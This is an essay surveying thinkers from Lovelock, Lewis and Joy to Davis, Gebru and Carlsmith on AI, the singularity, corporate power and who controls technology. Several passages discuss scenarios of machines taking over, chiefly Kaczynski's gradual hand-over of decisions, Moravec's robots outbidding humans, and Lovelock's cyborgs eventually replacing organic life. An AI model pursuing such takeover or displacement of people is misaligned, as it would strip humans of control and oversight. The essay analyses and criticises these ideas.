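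Living things cool the Earth, mainly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Plant roots and soil microbes speed up the weathering of rock, which locks carbon away, and dead algae carry some carbon to the deep ocean. Lovelock worried that warming would weaken the marine part of this process. In The MIT Press Reader's *Gaia's Fever*, he explains that surface water above about 15 °C becomes a desert because its nutrients run out.

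Life could keep providing this service for a very long time. The Sun brightens by roughly 1 percent every 100 million years, and scientists used to think land plants would run out of carbon dioxide in about a billion years. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes 2024 research that extends this to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years, perhaps as far as the runaway greenhouse. The research assumes an upper limit of 65 °C for plants, based on a grass that survives beside hot springs with the help of a fungus. Most trees and crops would die out long before then.

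But machines could cool the planet in other ways. Lovelock himself suggested they might cover large areas with mirrors. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so a Sun 1 percent brighter would add 2.4 watts. If a square metre of mirror sends an extra 100 watts back to space (a rough guess that allows for night, clouds and haze), mirrors on 2.4 percent of the Earth's surface would cancel the increase. They would cover about 12 million square kilometres, somewhat more than Canada, and the machines would have 100 million years to build them. Machines might still prefer to keep forests, which repair themselves and don't have to be built, but they would not need them to survive.

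Lovelock's timescales are also hard to reconcile. Bryan Appleyard, who edited the book, says in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that Lovelock gave the Novacene about a century, whereas Powell reports about a billion years. In a century, the Sun brightens by about a millionth of one percent, too little to give the machines a reason to protect anything. Over a billion years, they would have plenty of time to replace every forest with mirrors. Lovelock also told Powell, in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, that the Earth's overheating might seem too distant for such fast minds to worry about.

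The present warming still gives machines a reason to act soon, but people are causing it, and restricting those who burn fossil fuels might be one of the simplest ways to stop it. Humans also have no special part in cooling the Earth. Microbes, algae and plants did so for billions of years without them, so even a machine that depended heavily on the living world would have more reason to protect those organisms than people.

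Lovelock more or less concedes this. He wrote that the cyborgs would need organic life "initially at least", and hoped only that people could enjoy a "peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the transition. Later, the cyborgs might replace plants with silicon equivalents that make electricity instead of oxygen. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," he wrote, and he did not expect the cyborgs to grieve. His argument therefore has the same weakness as Butler's, because dependence protects people only until the machines find a substitute.

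### Who is missing from the Novacene

Meehan Crist, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, found it lively and "a bit nuts". She suggests that the cyborgs might keep humans around out of nostalgia, since it is unclear whether the climate needs humans. She also complains that the book has no citations, and that Lovelock relies on computing power continuing to double even though growth in chip performance has shown signs of slowing.

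Her more serious objection is to his fatalism. Lovelock never considers that people might stop burning fossil fuels in time to save their civilisations. He calls the Anthropocene, the age in which humans reshape the planet, "an expression of nature" and a product of evolution. Crist replies that this makes events look inevitable and hides how a fairly small part of humanity has done most of the damage, to the planet and to everyone else. She writes that this framing "leaves no room for justice."

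The same criticism applies to the machines. Lovelock writes that "we" are the parents of the cyborgs, but most people have no part in designing them. AlphaZero, which he names as their ancestor, was built by DeepMind, a company owned by Google's parent. If a few firms build the cyborgs, they will choose what the early ones are for, and those choices might decide whether anyone gets a peaceful retirement. Lovelock told Appleyard that the Novacene "isn't a takeover of the world; it's an evolution". The distinction doesn't help much, because evolution includes many takeovers. Natural selection also explains which kinds of thing survive without giving anyone a reason to help them.

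### Accepting a humbler place without being overtaken

Some writers share Lovelock's wish to give humans a lesser place on Earth but don't want machines to take the higher one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Sustainable Future of Co-Creation* (2025), an article in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, criticizes AI ethics for focusing almost entirely on human welfare. It argues that people have always evolved together with other species, tools and climates, and that no single actor, not even humanity with AI's help, can control the whole Earth. It therefore holds that AI should be constrained by the planet's limits. It also says designers should consider those whom AI harms, such as badly paid data workers and endangered species, and ask why anyone should build superintelligence before asking when it will arrive.

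Humility in this sense gives humans more responsibility, whereas Lovelock's would have them retire. The article compares the proper human role to that of an orchestra conductor. Conducting is not a very humble job, but the comparison shows that people can give up a claim to superiority without giving up influence. The article is less convincing when it counts electricity and greenhouse gases among humanity's "companions", because people can harm a forest or an animal but not carbon dioxide.

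The artist and writer James Bridle makes a similar case in *Ways of Being* (2022), using experiments on animals. Gibbons did badly on a standard test that required pulling in food with a string lying on the floor, because they live in trees and their hands are poor at picking things off flat surfaces. They succeeded when an experimenter raised the strings to shoulder height. Bridle concludes that intelligence takes many forms and depends on a creature's body and surroundings, so ranking every mind on one scale is a mistake. On this view, the AI built by large companies is one narrow kind of intelligence, shaped by its owners' aims. Bridle describes finding survey markers in the mountains of north-western Greece, where an oil company was using AI to help find new reserves.

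Bridle's argument is a good corrective to Lovelock's ranking of plants, people and cyborgs in ascending order. It gives less reason to think that people would be safe from cyborgs. People have cut down much of the gibbons' forest, even though gibbons have a remarkable intelligence of their own.

### Carlsmith on when to keep control and when to yield

People who are humble and appreciate other minds must still ask how much control they should try to keep. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up that question in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). He sympathizes with the wish to treat AI systems with respect and gentleness, but he recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan bears and treated them as friends until a bear killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. Treadwell was right to see the bears as more than threats, but he misjudged what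 they would do, and he could have respected them without trusting them with his life.

Carlsmith thinks people are justified in stopping AI systems from killing, robbing or overpowering them. Liberal societies demand this restraint of everybody, whatever their values, so people can enforce it on machines without assuming that human values must prevail forever. He is much more wary of people who want to secure the whole future for their own values, because they would be doing to later minds what they fear machines will do to them.

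He also points out that the usual reason for distrusting AI applies to humans. If small differences in values become disastrous once a mind has enormous power, then other people's values are dangerous too, including those of anyone who wins control of the machines. One of the essays discusses C. S. Lewis's 1943 argument that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others. Lewis had in mind a generation able to design the minds of all later generations.

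On this approach, yielding can be reasonable when the newcomers respect the people already there. Every generation hands the world to children whose values it only partly shaped, and few parents think they are entitled to prevent that. Lovelock's comparison of cyborgs to children is appealing because it recalls such cases. But his cyborgs might display people in an arboretum and later replace the air they breathe, which grown children do not normally do to their parents. The early Novacene might pass Carlsmith's test if people kept their rights and could leave the arboretum, but the later one, in which organic life dies out to suit its successors, plainly fails.

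The test is harder to apply when nobody uses force. Machines, or their owners, could buy up land, water and electricity at prices other people can't match, without crossing any legal boundary.

### AI's electricity use and who orders it

Lovelock thought the Novacene had already begun, so his account can be compared with AI's effects on the planet so far. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today, with AI as the main cause of the growth. The research firm Gartner, which counts somewhat differently, estimated 448 terawatt-hours for 2025 and projected 980 for 2030, with the share used by servers built for AI rising from about a fifth to 44 percent. More efficient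 chips or weaker demand could keep electricity use below these forecasts.

Nearly all this electricity turns into heat, but the heat hardly matters. Spread over the Earth, the 2030 figure comes to about 0.0002 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap more than 3. The emissions from generating the power matter more. The agency put them at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly half a percent of all emissions from energy use, and expected about 300 million by 2035. It also estimated that existing AI applications, such as those that reduce energy waste in factories and buildings, could cut emissions by several times as much if people adopted them widely, though it saw no sign yet that wide adoption was certain.

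Data centres' electricity demand can be larger locally than their global share suggests. In Ireland, they used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024, more than all the country's urban homes. The United States has the largest share of the world's data-centre electricity consumption. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power there from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner had shut down for economic reasons.

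A few very large companies, not AI systems trying to keep themselves cool, ordered all of this with help from utilities and governments, because they expect to sell what the machines produce. So far, AI has increased what humans take from the Earth. Most of the people who share the power grids and the climate with these data centres had no say in building them.

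## Joy, Lanier and Winner on who decides and who benefits

Between 2000 and 2002, Bill Joy, Jaron Lanier and Langdon Winner asked who would make the decisions that Kurzweil and others presented as the next step in evolution, and who would gain from them. Their complaint about the singularity was much the same as the one about AI's data centres, which most people had no say in building. The British writer C. S. Lewis had worked out the basic argument in 1943, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

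### Lewis on power over nature

Lewis (1944), in *The Abolition of Man*, asked who holds "Man's power over Nature". He pointed out that people can fly or listen to the radio only if others let them buy a ticket or a set, and that aeroplanes and radio also make them targets for bombs and propaganda. He described this as a power held by some men "which they may, or may not, allow other men to profit by". He argued that contraceptives give the living power over later generations, because the living can decide whether those generations will exist and, if they use contraception for selective breeding, what they will be like.

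Lewis's claim is too sweeping if it is applied to all technology. Anyone with a pot and some firewood can boil water to make it safe, and nobody can take back the eradication of smallpox. It fits best when a technology is expensive and only a few people can supply it, and when those suppliers can cut off anyone who uses it. A large AI system that runs in its owner's data centre fits that description.

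Lewis also considered how power passes between generations. Each generation has power over the next, but it also limits the power of earlier generations when it changes what they left, so power doesn't simply accumulate. If one generation learned to design its descendants' minds, the descendants would be weaker than their designers, however good their machines were. Only a few planners would do the designing, so the final conquest of nature would mean the rule of those few over everyone who came later. Lewis added that such planners would treat all values as products to manufacture, which would leave them only their own impulses as a guide, and nature would rule them through those impulses. This last step is weak, because people who doubt that values are objective still love their children, but the argument about power doesn't depend on it.

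Lewis's argument also applies without superintelligence, or even very good technology. Governments have long used schools and broadcasting to shape children who cannot consent, with a very imperfect grasp of psychology. The online journal Public Discourse suggested that Facebook's data on its users might bring us close to the "perfect applied psychology" Lewis had imagined, but that gave Facebook too much credit, since political adverts of that period usually changed few minds.

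### Kaczynski's two futures

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One gloomy passage troubled Joy most, and he learned only when he turned the page that Theodore Kaczynski had written it.

Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and wounded many others with bombs over 17 years. One bomb badly injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. The passage comes from Kaczynski's manifesto, which two American newspapers published under duress and which led his brother to recognise him. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called the attacks murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it.

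Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and saw two possible outcomes. In one, the machines come to make all the decisions, though people never vote for this and the machines never seize power. People hand over more and more decisions because machines get better results, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for anyone to make intelligently. By then, switching the machines off would "amount to suicide".

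In the other scenario, people keep control of the machines, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems. Kaczynski thought this was already the case in his own day, but he expected the elite to gain better techniques for controlling everyone else and to stop needing their work. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity. A more humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out. A kind-hearted one might look after them, give them wholesome hobbies and "treat" anyone who was dissatisfied, so that they lived like domestic animals.

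A third possibility is that large numbers of people might control the machines through elections, courts, unions or public ownership. Kaczynski ruled this out by assuming that elites run every large system, but voters and judges sometimes overrule the people in charge of banks and power companies. The first two outcomes could also happen together. An elite that relied on machine advice to stay in power might become as dependent on machines as everyone else, and lose control too.

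The first outcome requires much less than superintelligence. Electricity grids and payment networks are not intelligent, yet no modern country could shut either down for a month without enormous harm. People remain in charge of them because enough engineers still understand the parts well enough to repair and replace them. If AI systems took over that work too, the dependence could become very hard to reverse, even with systems no better than good engineers.

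The second outcome is harder to reach because it depends on machines doing nearly all the work. Partial automation can even make some workers more powerful. If machines did 95 percent of the work at a port, the few people who did the rest could still close it by going on strike, though the workers who had lost their jobs could not. Researchers who later modeled elite rule have had to ask how much automation it takes before the remaining workers lose this power.

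Joy found a similar forecast in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared people with the marsupials of South America, which northern mammals displaced when the two continents joined. He expected competition among robot companies to push the price of land, energy and materials beyond what humans could pay. The biology is doubtful, since the big marsupial-like predators seem to have mostly died out before their northern rivals arrived, and opossums spread north and did well. The economic argument is better, and it doesn't require the robots to be hostile. Moravec thought governments could avoid this outcome by taxing the robot companies and supporting people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. So in his scenario, human survival depends on who controls the tax system.

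### Joy's proposal to give up some research

Joy worried most about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. A released virus or a tiny self-copying machine could spread, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought small groups could use these technologies with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require. Governments had developed most weapons of mass destruction in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies for profit, which made them much harder to stop.

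Joy did not think anyone needed to intend the result. The Manhattan Project began because its scientists feared a German atomic bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the Americans dropped the bomb because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the unilateral American decision to stop developing biological weapons, followed by the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. He also wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but far larger, and he admitted that companies would resist revealing their secrets to it.

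The biological weapons treaty is a poor model for verification because, unlike the chemical weapons treaty, it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly broke it, and in 2001, a year after Joy's essay, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for it. The treaty still strengthened the norm against such weapons, but Joy needed an example of successful verification and did not have one.

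Joy also got the timing wrong. He thought molecular machines able to build almost anything were quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. Engineered viruses remain a serious concern, and they don't require superintelligence.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) said that he shared Joy's fears and had helped to cause them. He objected only to the breadth of Joy's proposal. In his view, nanotechnology results from many unconnected projects making things smaller, so there is no single programme to stop. He too quoted Kaczynski, who had argued that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad ones. Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild. One design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle would make each machine fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that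 cutting the connection would stop it from multiplying.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people can manage such risks. He estimated that defences had kept the damage to well under a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers, and he expected people to respond much more intensely to something lethal. But a company can wipe an infected computer and restore it from a backup. Defences against computer viruses also improved through many small disasters, and a lethal plague might not give people as many chances to learn.

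Both men's remedies bring back the question of who rules. Joy fears both a tiny elite and the "terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", but measures against the second danger tend to worsen the first. Inspectors who can search every laboratory have great power over science, and whoever runs Merkle's server controls every machine that depends on it. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, objects that relinquishment is a "utopian fantasy" if it is voluntary and a "frightening dystopia" if governments enforce it. That objection goes too far, since governments enforce rules on explosives and dangerous germs without becoming dictatorships. Still, Joy said much more about how to check scientists than about how to check inspectors.

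### How society shapes technology

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid thought Joy's pessimism came from the same mistake as technology enthusiasts' euphoria. Both camps looked at a technology by itself and projected its path into the future, with either delight or despair. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) called this tunnel vision and traced it to technological determinism. They argued that technology and society shape each other. Joy had written that people were heading into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", and they replied that he was looking for the brakes in the wrong place.

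Brown and Duguid had good examples of failed extrapolation. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted homes and cars that ran on uranium. In 1974 experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Malthus's reasoning implied that by 2000 the population could grow 256-fold while food production grew ninefold. The population actually grew about sixfold, and the food supply kept up. They pointed out that Malthus's error did harm because it helped justify cruel treatment of the poor. People who are terrified of a new technology may likewise give up civil liberties too easily.

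Genetically modified food was their main case. In the late 1990s, both its supporters and its opponents thought it was unstoppable. Then European regulators, Indian protesters and wary shoppers intervened. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, but dealing with contaminated crops cost it hundreds of millions. A supporter told the New York Times that food biotechnology was dead.

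Farmers now plant more than four times the area of genetically modified crops that they did in 2000, including over 90 percent of American maize and soybeans, while most of Europe still grows almost none. Brown and Duguid were right that society can redirect a technology, but resistance to these crops worked in some places and hardly at all in others. Where it worked, it did so largely because shoppers could refuse to buy the food. People have much less power over a technology when someone else uses it on them, as when a bank or a government uses software to judge them.

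Brown and Duguid's reassurance about robots is out of date. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's command of language or ability to learn. AI systems now talk fluently and learn from enormous amounts of text, so anyone relying on that part of their reply needs a new argument. Their argument about institutions doesn't depend on what machines can learn. They wanted people to invent new institutions as energetically as they invent machines, and recalled how Americans had responded to industrialisation with antitrust laws, unions and civil rights groups. Those institutions were useful because machines and their owners were powerful, whether or not the machines could think. But they took decades to build, and a fast change would leave far less time to build new ones.

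### Lanier on making software look intelligent

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, thought Joy had accepted too much of Kurzweil's forecast. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its followers hold that people are only patterns of information, that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity, and that faster chips will bring better software. They conclude that computers will soon become the masters of life and matter, perhaps around 2020.

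Lanier was more interested in what these beliefs do to people in the meantime. He pointed out that a machine might pass the Turing test because the human judge has become less intelligent, though people usually conclude that the machine has become intelligent. His example was the American credit rating. People borrow money they don't need because a simple program gives them a better rating for having borrowed. As he put it, we "make ourselves stupid" so that the software seems smart.

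This is why Lanier charges that talk of intelligent machines hides human responsibility. People at a company wrote the credit formula, and others decided to rely on it. If everyone treats the score as a clever machine's judgment, nobody seems to have made the decision, and the borrower has to adapt. The same thing can happen on a much larger scale if people treat a takeover by computers as inevitable, because those who build and sell the machines then need not explain why they are doing it. Lanier compared the expected takeover to the "historical predestination" of some of the worst ideologies.

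One objection is that borrowers also tried to impress human bank managers, who often turned people down because of their race or sex, and that a formula can be fairer. But American law supports Lanier's point about responsibility, because it makes lenders give a reason when they refuse credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Lawmakers could require this because they held lenders responsible for the formulas they used. More complicated software makes that duty harder to fulfil, even when it falls well short of superintelligence, as in Müller's example of the expert who can't tell why a program refused an application.

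Lanier's technical forecast was much less successful. He expected software to stay bad however fast hardware became. His laptop once took an hour to index his files, and ten years later a far faster one took all night. This is partly because the work often grows faster than the size of the problem. Comparing every pair among 1,000 files takes 499,500 comparisons, and among 2,000 files it takes nearly 2 million. He joked that maintaining all this software would turn the Earth into "a planet of helpdesks" and give almost everyone a job. AI developers later found that training on more data with more computing power produced much more capable software, so faster chips helped far more than he expected.

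At the end of *One Half a Manifesto*, published on Edge, Lanier also predicted that bad software would keep treatments for ageing expensive, so that only a few people would get to live almost forever. Kurzweil expected falling prices to bring such treatments to nearly everyone. Lanier's reason looks doubtful now that software has improved, but patents or scarce specialists could have the same effect. He also noted that computers let people make a fortune in months instead of decades. Since the rich still live as long as before, or longer, they have more time to become richer still, and this requires only efficient markets.

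### Winner on the missing public

Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York, made the most political version of the argument. His essay *Are Humans Obsolete?*, published in The Hedgehog Review in 2002, describes a change in how the champions of technology justify it. For centuries they had said that progress was for humanity. Francis Bacon wrote in 1605 that knowledge should serve "the relief of man's estate". Winner noticed that humanity was ceasing to be the intended beneficiary. Moravec expected robots to replace people, and Kurzweil predicted the best future for those who merged with machines.

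The old promise that progress would help people was often false. Children who worked in the early cotton mills got very little from the steam engine. But the promise gave people a way to object, because reformers could point to those children and say that progress was failing the people it was supposed to help. If progress is instead for intelligence, or for whatever comes after humans, someone who loses everything can't make that complaint, because they are merely obsolete.

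Winner also asked who was entitled to speak for humankind. Writers on the singularity often say that "we" will go beyond our limits and build our successors, but these writers are a small number of scientists, inventors and entrepreneurs whom nobody chose to represent anyone else. Joy's essay has the same problem, though he argued for caution. He discussed the matter with friends who were leading scientists and raised it at the Aspen Institute. He wanted a much larger discussion, but the places he named for it were mostly gatherings of experts.

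The public has no role in the change as these writers describe it. An inevitable change leaves nothing to vote on, and one that comes about through thousands of investments, research projects and purchases has no single moment when anyone could vote on it. By the time a parliament considers a new technology, companies have already sold it and customers rely on it.

Customers have some say over technology, as a defender of the technologists would point out, because they choose what to buy and could ruin a company by refusing its products. But their choices determine only whether a product sells, not what engineers try to build next, and people who never bought the product have no such influence even though they have to live with its effects. Public decisions have their own problems, since voters may know little about the technology and one country's voters can't decide for the rest of the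 world. Still, the bans on human cloning show that legislatures can sometimes act before a technology arrives, so Winner's complaint is too strong if it means that the public can never have a say.

His first observation is also now dated. OpenAI announced in 2015 that it wanted to benefit "humanity as a whole", and other AI companies now make similar promises. These promises give people back some grounds for complaint, but the companies still decide what counts as a benefit, and later critics of corporations made that power their main subject. Winner's argument does not depend on machines ever becoming superintelligent, because investors and governments act on what they expect. A forecast can therefore influence investment and laws for years before anyone finds out that it was wrong.

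## The singularity as a source of corporate authority

Winner complained that a few scientists and entrepreneurs spoke for humankind though no one had chosen them to. In *Whose Singularity?*, Andrew Davis (2021) makes a similar complaint about corporations, arguing that talk of a coming singularity helps them gain authority over social life that no electorate gave them. If he is right, such talk increases some people's control over others.

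### From immortality to sovereignty

Davis's argument has four steps.

1. Only people make technology, and they always make it to serve human agendas, whether economic, political or personal.
2. Futurists and executives describe AI as the next stage of evolution, so its arrival seems inevitable and nobody asks whose agenda it serves. People who dread the machines often make the same mistake.
3. The promise of transcendence hides those agendas further. Davis takes "the Singularity" in Kurzweil's sense, as the merger of human minds with machines, and thinks its real attraction is escape from death.
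4. Meanwhile, the companies that build AI also run the phones, platforms and data systems that people need in order to work and socialise. These companies increasingly decide how society is organised, and voters can't remove them.

Davis takes his idea of authority from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined sovereignty as a monopoly over the last decision. He also draws on Joshua Barkan, who argues that states gave corporations the rights of citizens without the duties. A corporation can outlive all its members, and Davis thinks its executives want the same longevity. An owner who had merged with an AI system would never have to pass wealth and control to the next generation. Lanier earlier made a milder version of this point about rich people who live longer.

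The third step is the weakest. Davis points out that the head of Google's investment arm founded a company in 2013 to "solve" death and the investor Peter Thiel has put money into similar projects. But a company that only wanted to sell software would build much the same AI systems and data centres. Davis also says that Kurzweil doesn't address who would get to merge, but Kurzweil has repeatedly answered, perhaps poorly, that falling prices will let nearly everyone do it.

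Davis goes too far in the fourth step when he suggests that corporations could become states. One of his examples is a set of barges that he says Google could have kept in international waters for a couple of years at a time. Google said it wanted them as floating showrooms, and it dropped the project after the US Coast Guard raised concerns about fire safety. The Coast Guard was the sovereign in this case, by Schmitt's definition. The American government has also barred Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, from selling its best chips to China.

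Companies can still have a great deal of authority even if their decisions aren't final. They choose what an AI system will refuse to do, what it costs and when to retire an older version, and hundreds of millions of users have to adapt. A government could overrule most of these choices but rarely does.

### Eugenics, profit or bad science

Other critics agree with Davis that visions of superintelligence serve powerful people, but they disagree about what drives them.

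In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. They blame a set of ideas they call the "TESCREAL bundle", named for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* gives their thesis that the goal of AGI is rooted in the British and American eugenics movement and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they base this on eugenicists' role in founding transhumanism, the movements' overlapping members and donors, and a shared obsession with IQ.

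Gebru and Torres are partly right about the history. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins don't show whether it is true or what people use it for now. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed much of modern statistics, and critics of biased software use their methods. Gebru and Torres's argument about safety is better. An engineer can test a bridge with the heaviest load it is meant to carry, but nobody can list all the conditions to test for a system meant to do everything. They want developers to build systems with a defined purpose instead.

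In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in *Noema*, James O'Sullivan (2025) argues that profit explains why executives warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology, and that doing both makes them look like humanity's indispensable guardians. His main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire them all. Altman returned within days, and most of the board left. OpenAI had designed this board to put its mission above its investors' interests, so the case is good evidence that the design failed.

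O'Sullivan also describes how forecasting AGI can help bring it about. Investors who expect AGI soon fund the companies that promise it. Researchers go where the money is, governments hesitate to regulate their national champions, and other kinds of AI research struggle for funds. This is plausible, but it conflicts with his habit of calling superintelligence merely hypothetical. If the forecast attracts enough money and talent to come true, people have more reason to prepare for superintelligence.

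The astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker focuses more on whether the visions are possible. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that the singularity, cities on Mars and endless growth conflict with what scientists know, and that billionaires like these ideas because they seem to offer a way past every limit. For example, if humanity's energy use of about 20 trillion watts grew by 3 percent a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in roughly a thousand years. Becker wants governments to tax the largest fortunes away.

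Davis wrote in 2021 that existing AI lacked any understanding of language and could not operate without human intervention, and he called AGI a possibility but "not a probability". AI systems have since improved greatly in both respects, which weakens that part of his essay and much of Becker's scepticism about AI. But O'Sullivan's argument about profit would become more urgent if the technology worked, because a company with a superintelligence would have far more power than one with a good story about it.

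### Whether fear of extinction distracts people

O'Sullivan says that debates about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. He mentions Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and moderators who watch violent material so that AI systems can learn to filter it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts individuals from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read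 nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted *p*-value indicates how surprising a result would be if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would have looked significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone.

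| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
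| Present harms have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, mostly by amounts that could easily be due to chance. The seventh, perceived impact in the second study, fell, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants also consistently thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

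This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but it can't show what years of such headlines do. Survey respondents can also rate every risk as worrying, while a regulator with a limited staff has to choose which risks to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, therefore treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question.

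O'Sullivan's evidence about governments is mixed. He points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models, but President Trump had revoked the order almost a year before the essay appeared. Britain is a better example, because it set up a government institute to study extreme risks from AI, and in 2025 ministers said the institute would not focus on bias. But they wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security, so fear of superintelligence was probably not the reason.

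In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms. They note that Biden's order also covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They also cite steady or growing public interest in AI ethics. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's extreme risks, but their examples are easy to check. The figures on public interest are weaker evidence than they seem, because present harms might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction. Overall, the warnings do not seem to distract individuals, and no one has shown that they distract governments.

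### Who owns the computers

There is clearer evidence that a few companies control AI hardware. In a 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the total computing power had risen from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The United States had about three-quarters of the total. The study covered only a fraction of the world's AI computers, but the increase is so large that including the rest would be unlikely to reverse it.

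Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment that year, 77 percent more than in 2025. That is more than three times what the US federal government spends on all research and development. AI is the main reason for the increase, though some of the money is for other things.

Even shareholders have little say in some of these companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, though he owns only about an eighth of the shares, and Google's two founders control about half the votes at Alphabet. Microsoft and Amazon have no such controlling owner.

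None of this shows that visions of the singularity caused or justified the concentration. A few companies came to control railways and oil without such visions. Training a large AI system is expensive however many people use it, which gives big companies an advantage, and three of these four already dominated cloud computing before ChatGPT appeared.

The singularity vision probably matters most for companies that lose money. OpenAI used to warn investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Few companies could say that and still raise billions. But OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and critics can hold the company to that promise.

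The four companies also compete with one another, with AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and with Chinese firms that let anyone download their models. So no company is the single corporate sovereign Davis fears, but competition doesn't give the public a say in whether the companies should be racing.

### What the authors say about inevitability

Davis accuses most utopians and pessimists of technological determinism. The charge fits Vinge, who wrote that the singularity will happen if it can, and Kurzweil, who thinks political objections won't stop technological progress. It doesn't fit Good, who wanted the United Nations to control the one superintelligent machine, or Russell, who thinks a different way of designing AI would avoid the danger.

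The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the subject respectable, is harder to classify. A 2020 article in Current Affairs quotes his picture of humanity as a bus full of quarrelling children, speeding down a mountain road with nobody driving. He told the story as a warning, which implies that people could still take control, even though it sounds fatalistic. The article also complains that writers on the singularity leave capitalism untouched, yet it quotes Bostrom's view that a society should respond to unacceptable inequality with taxes and free services instead of banning the technology that causes it.

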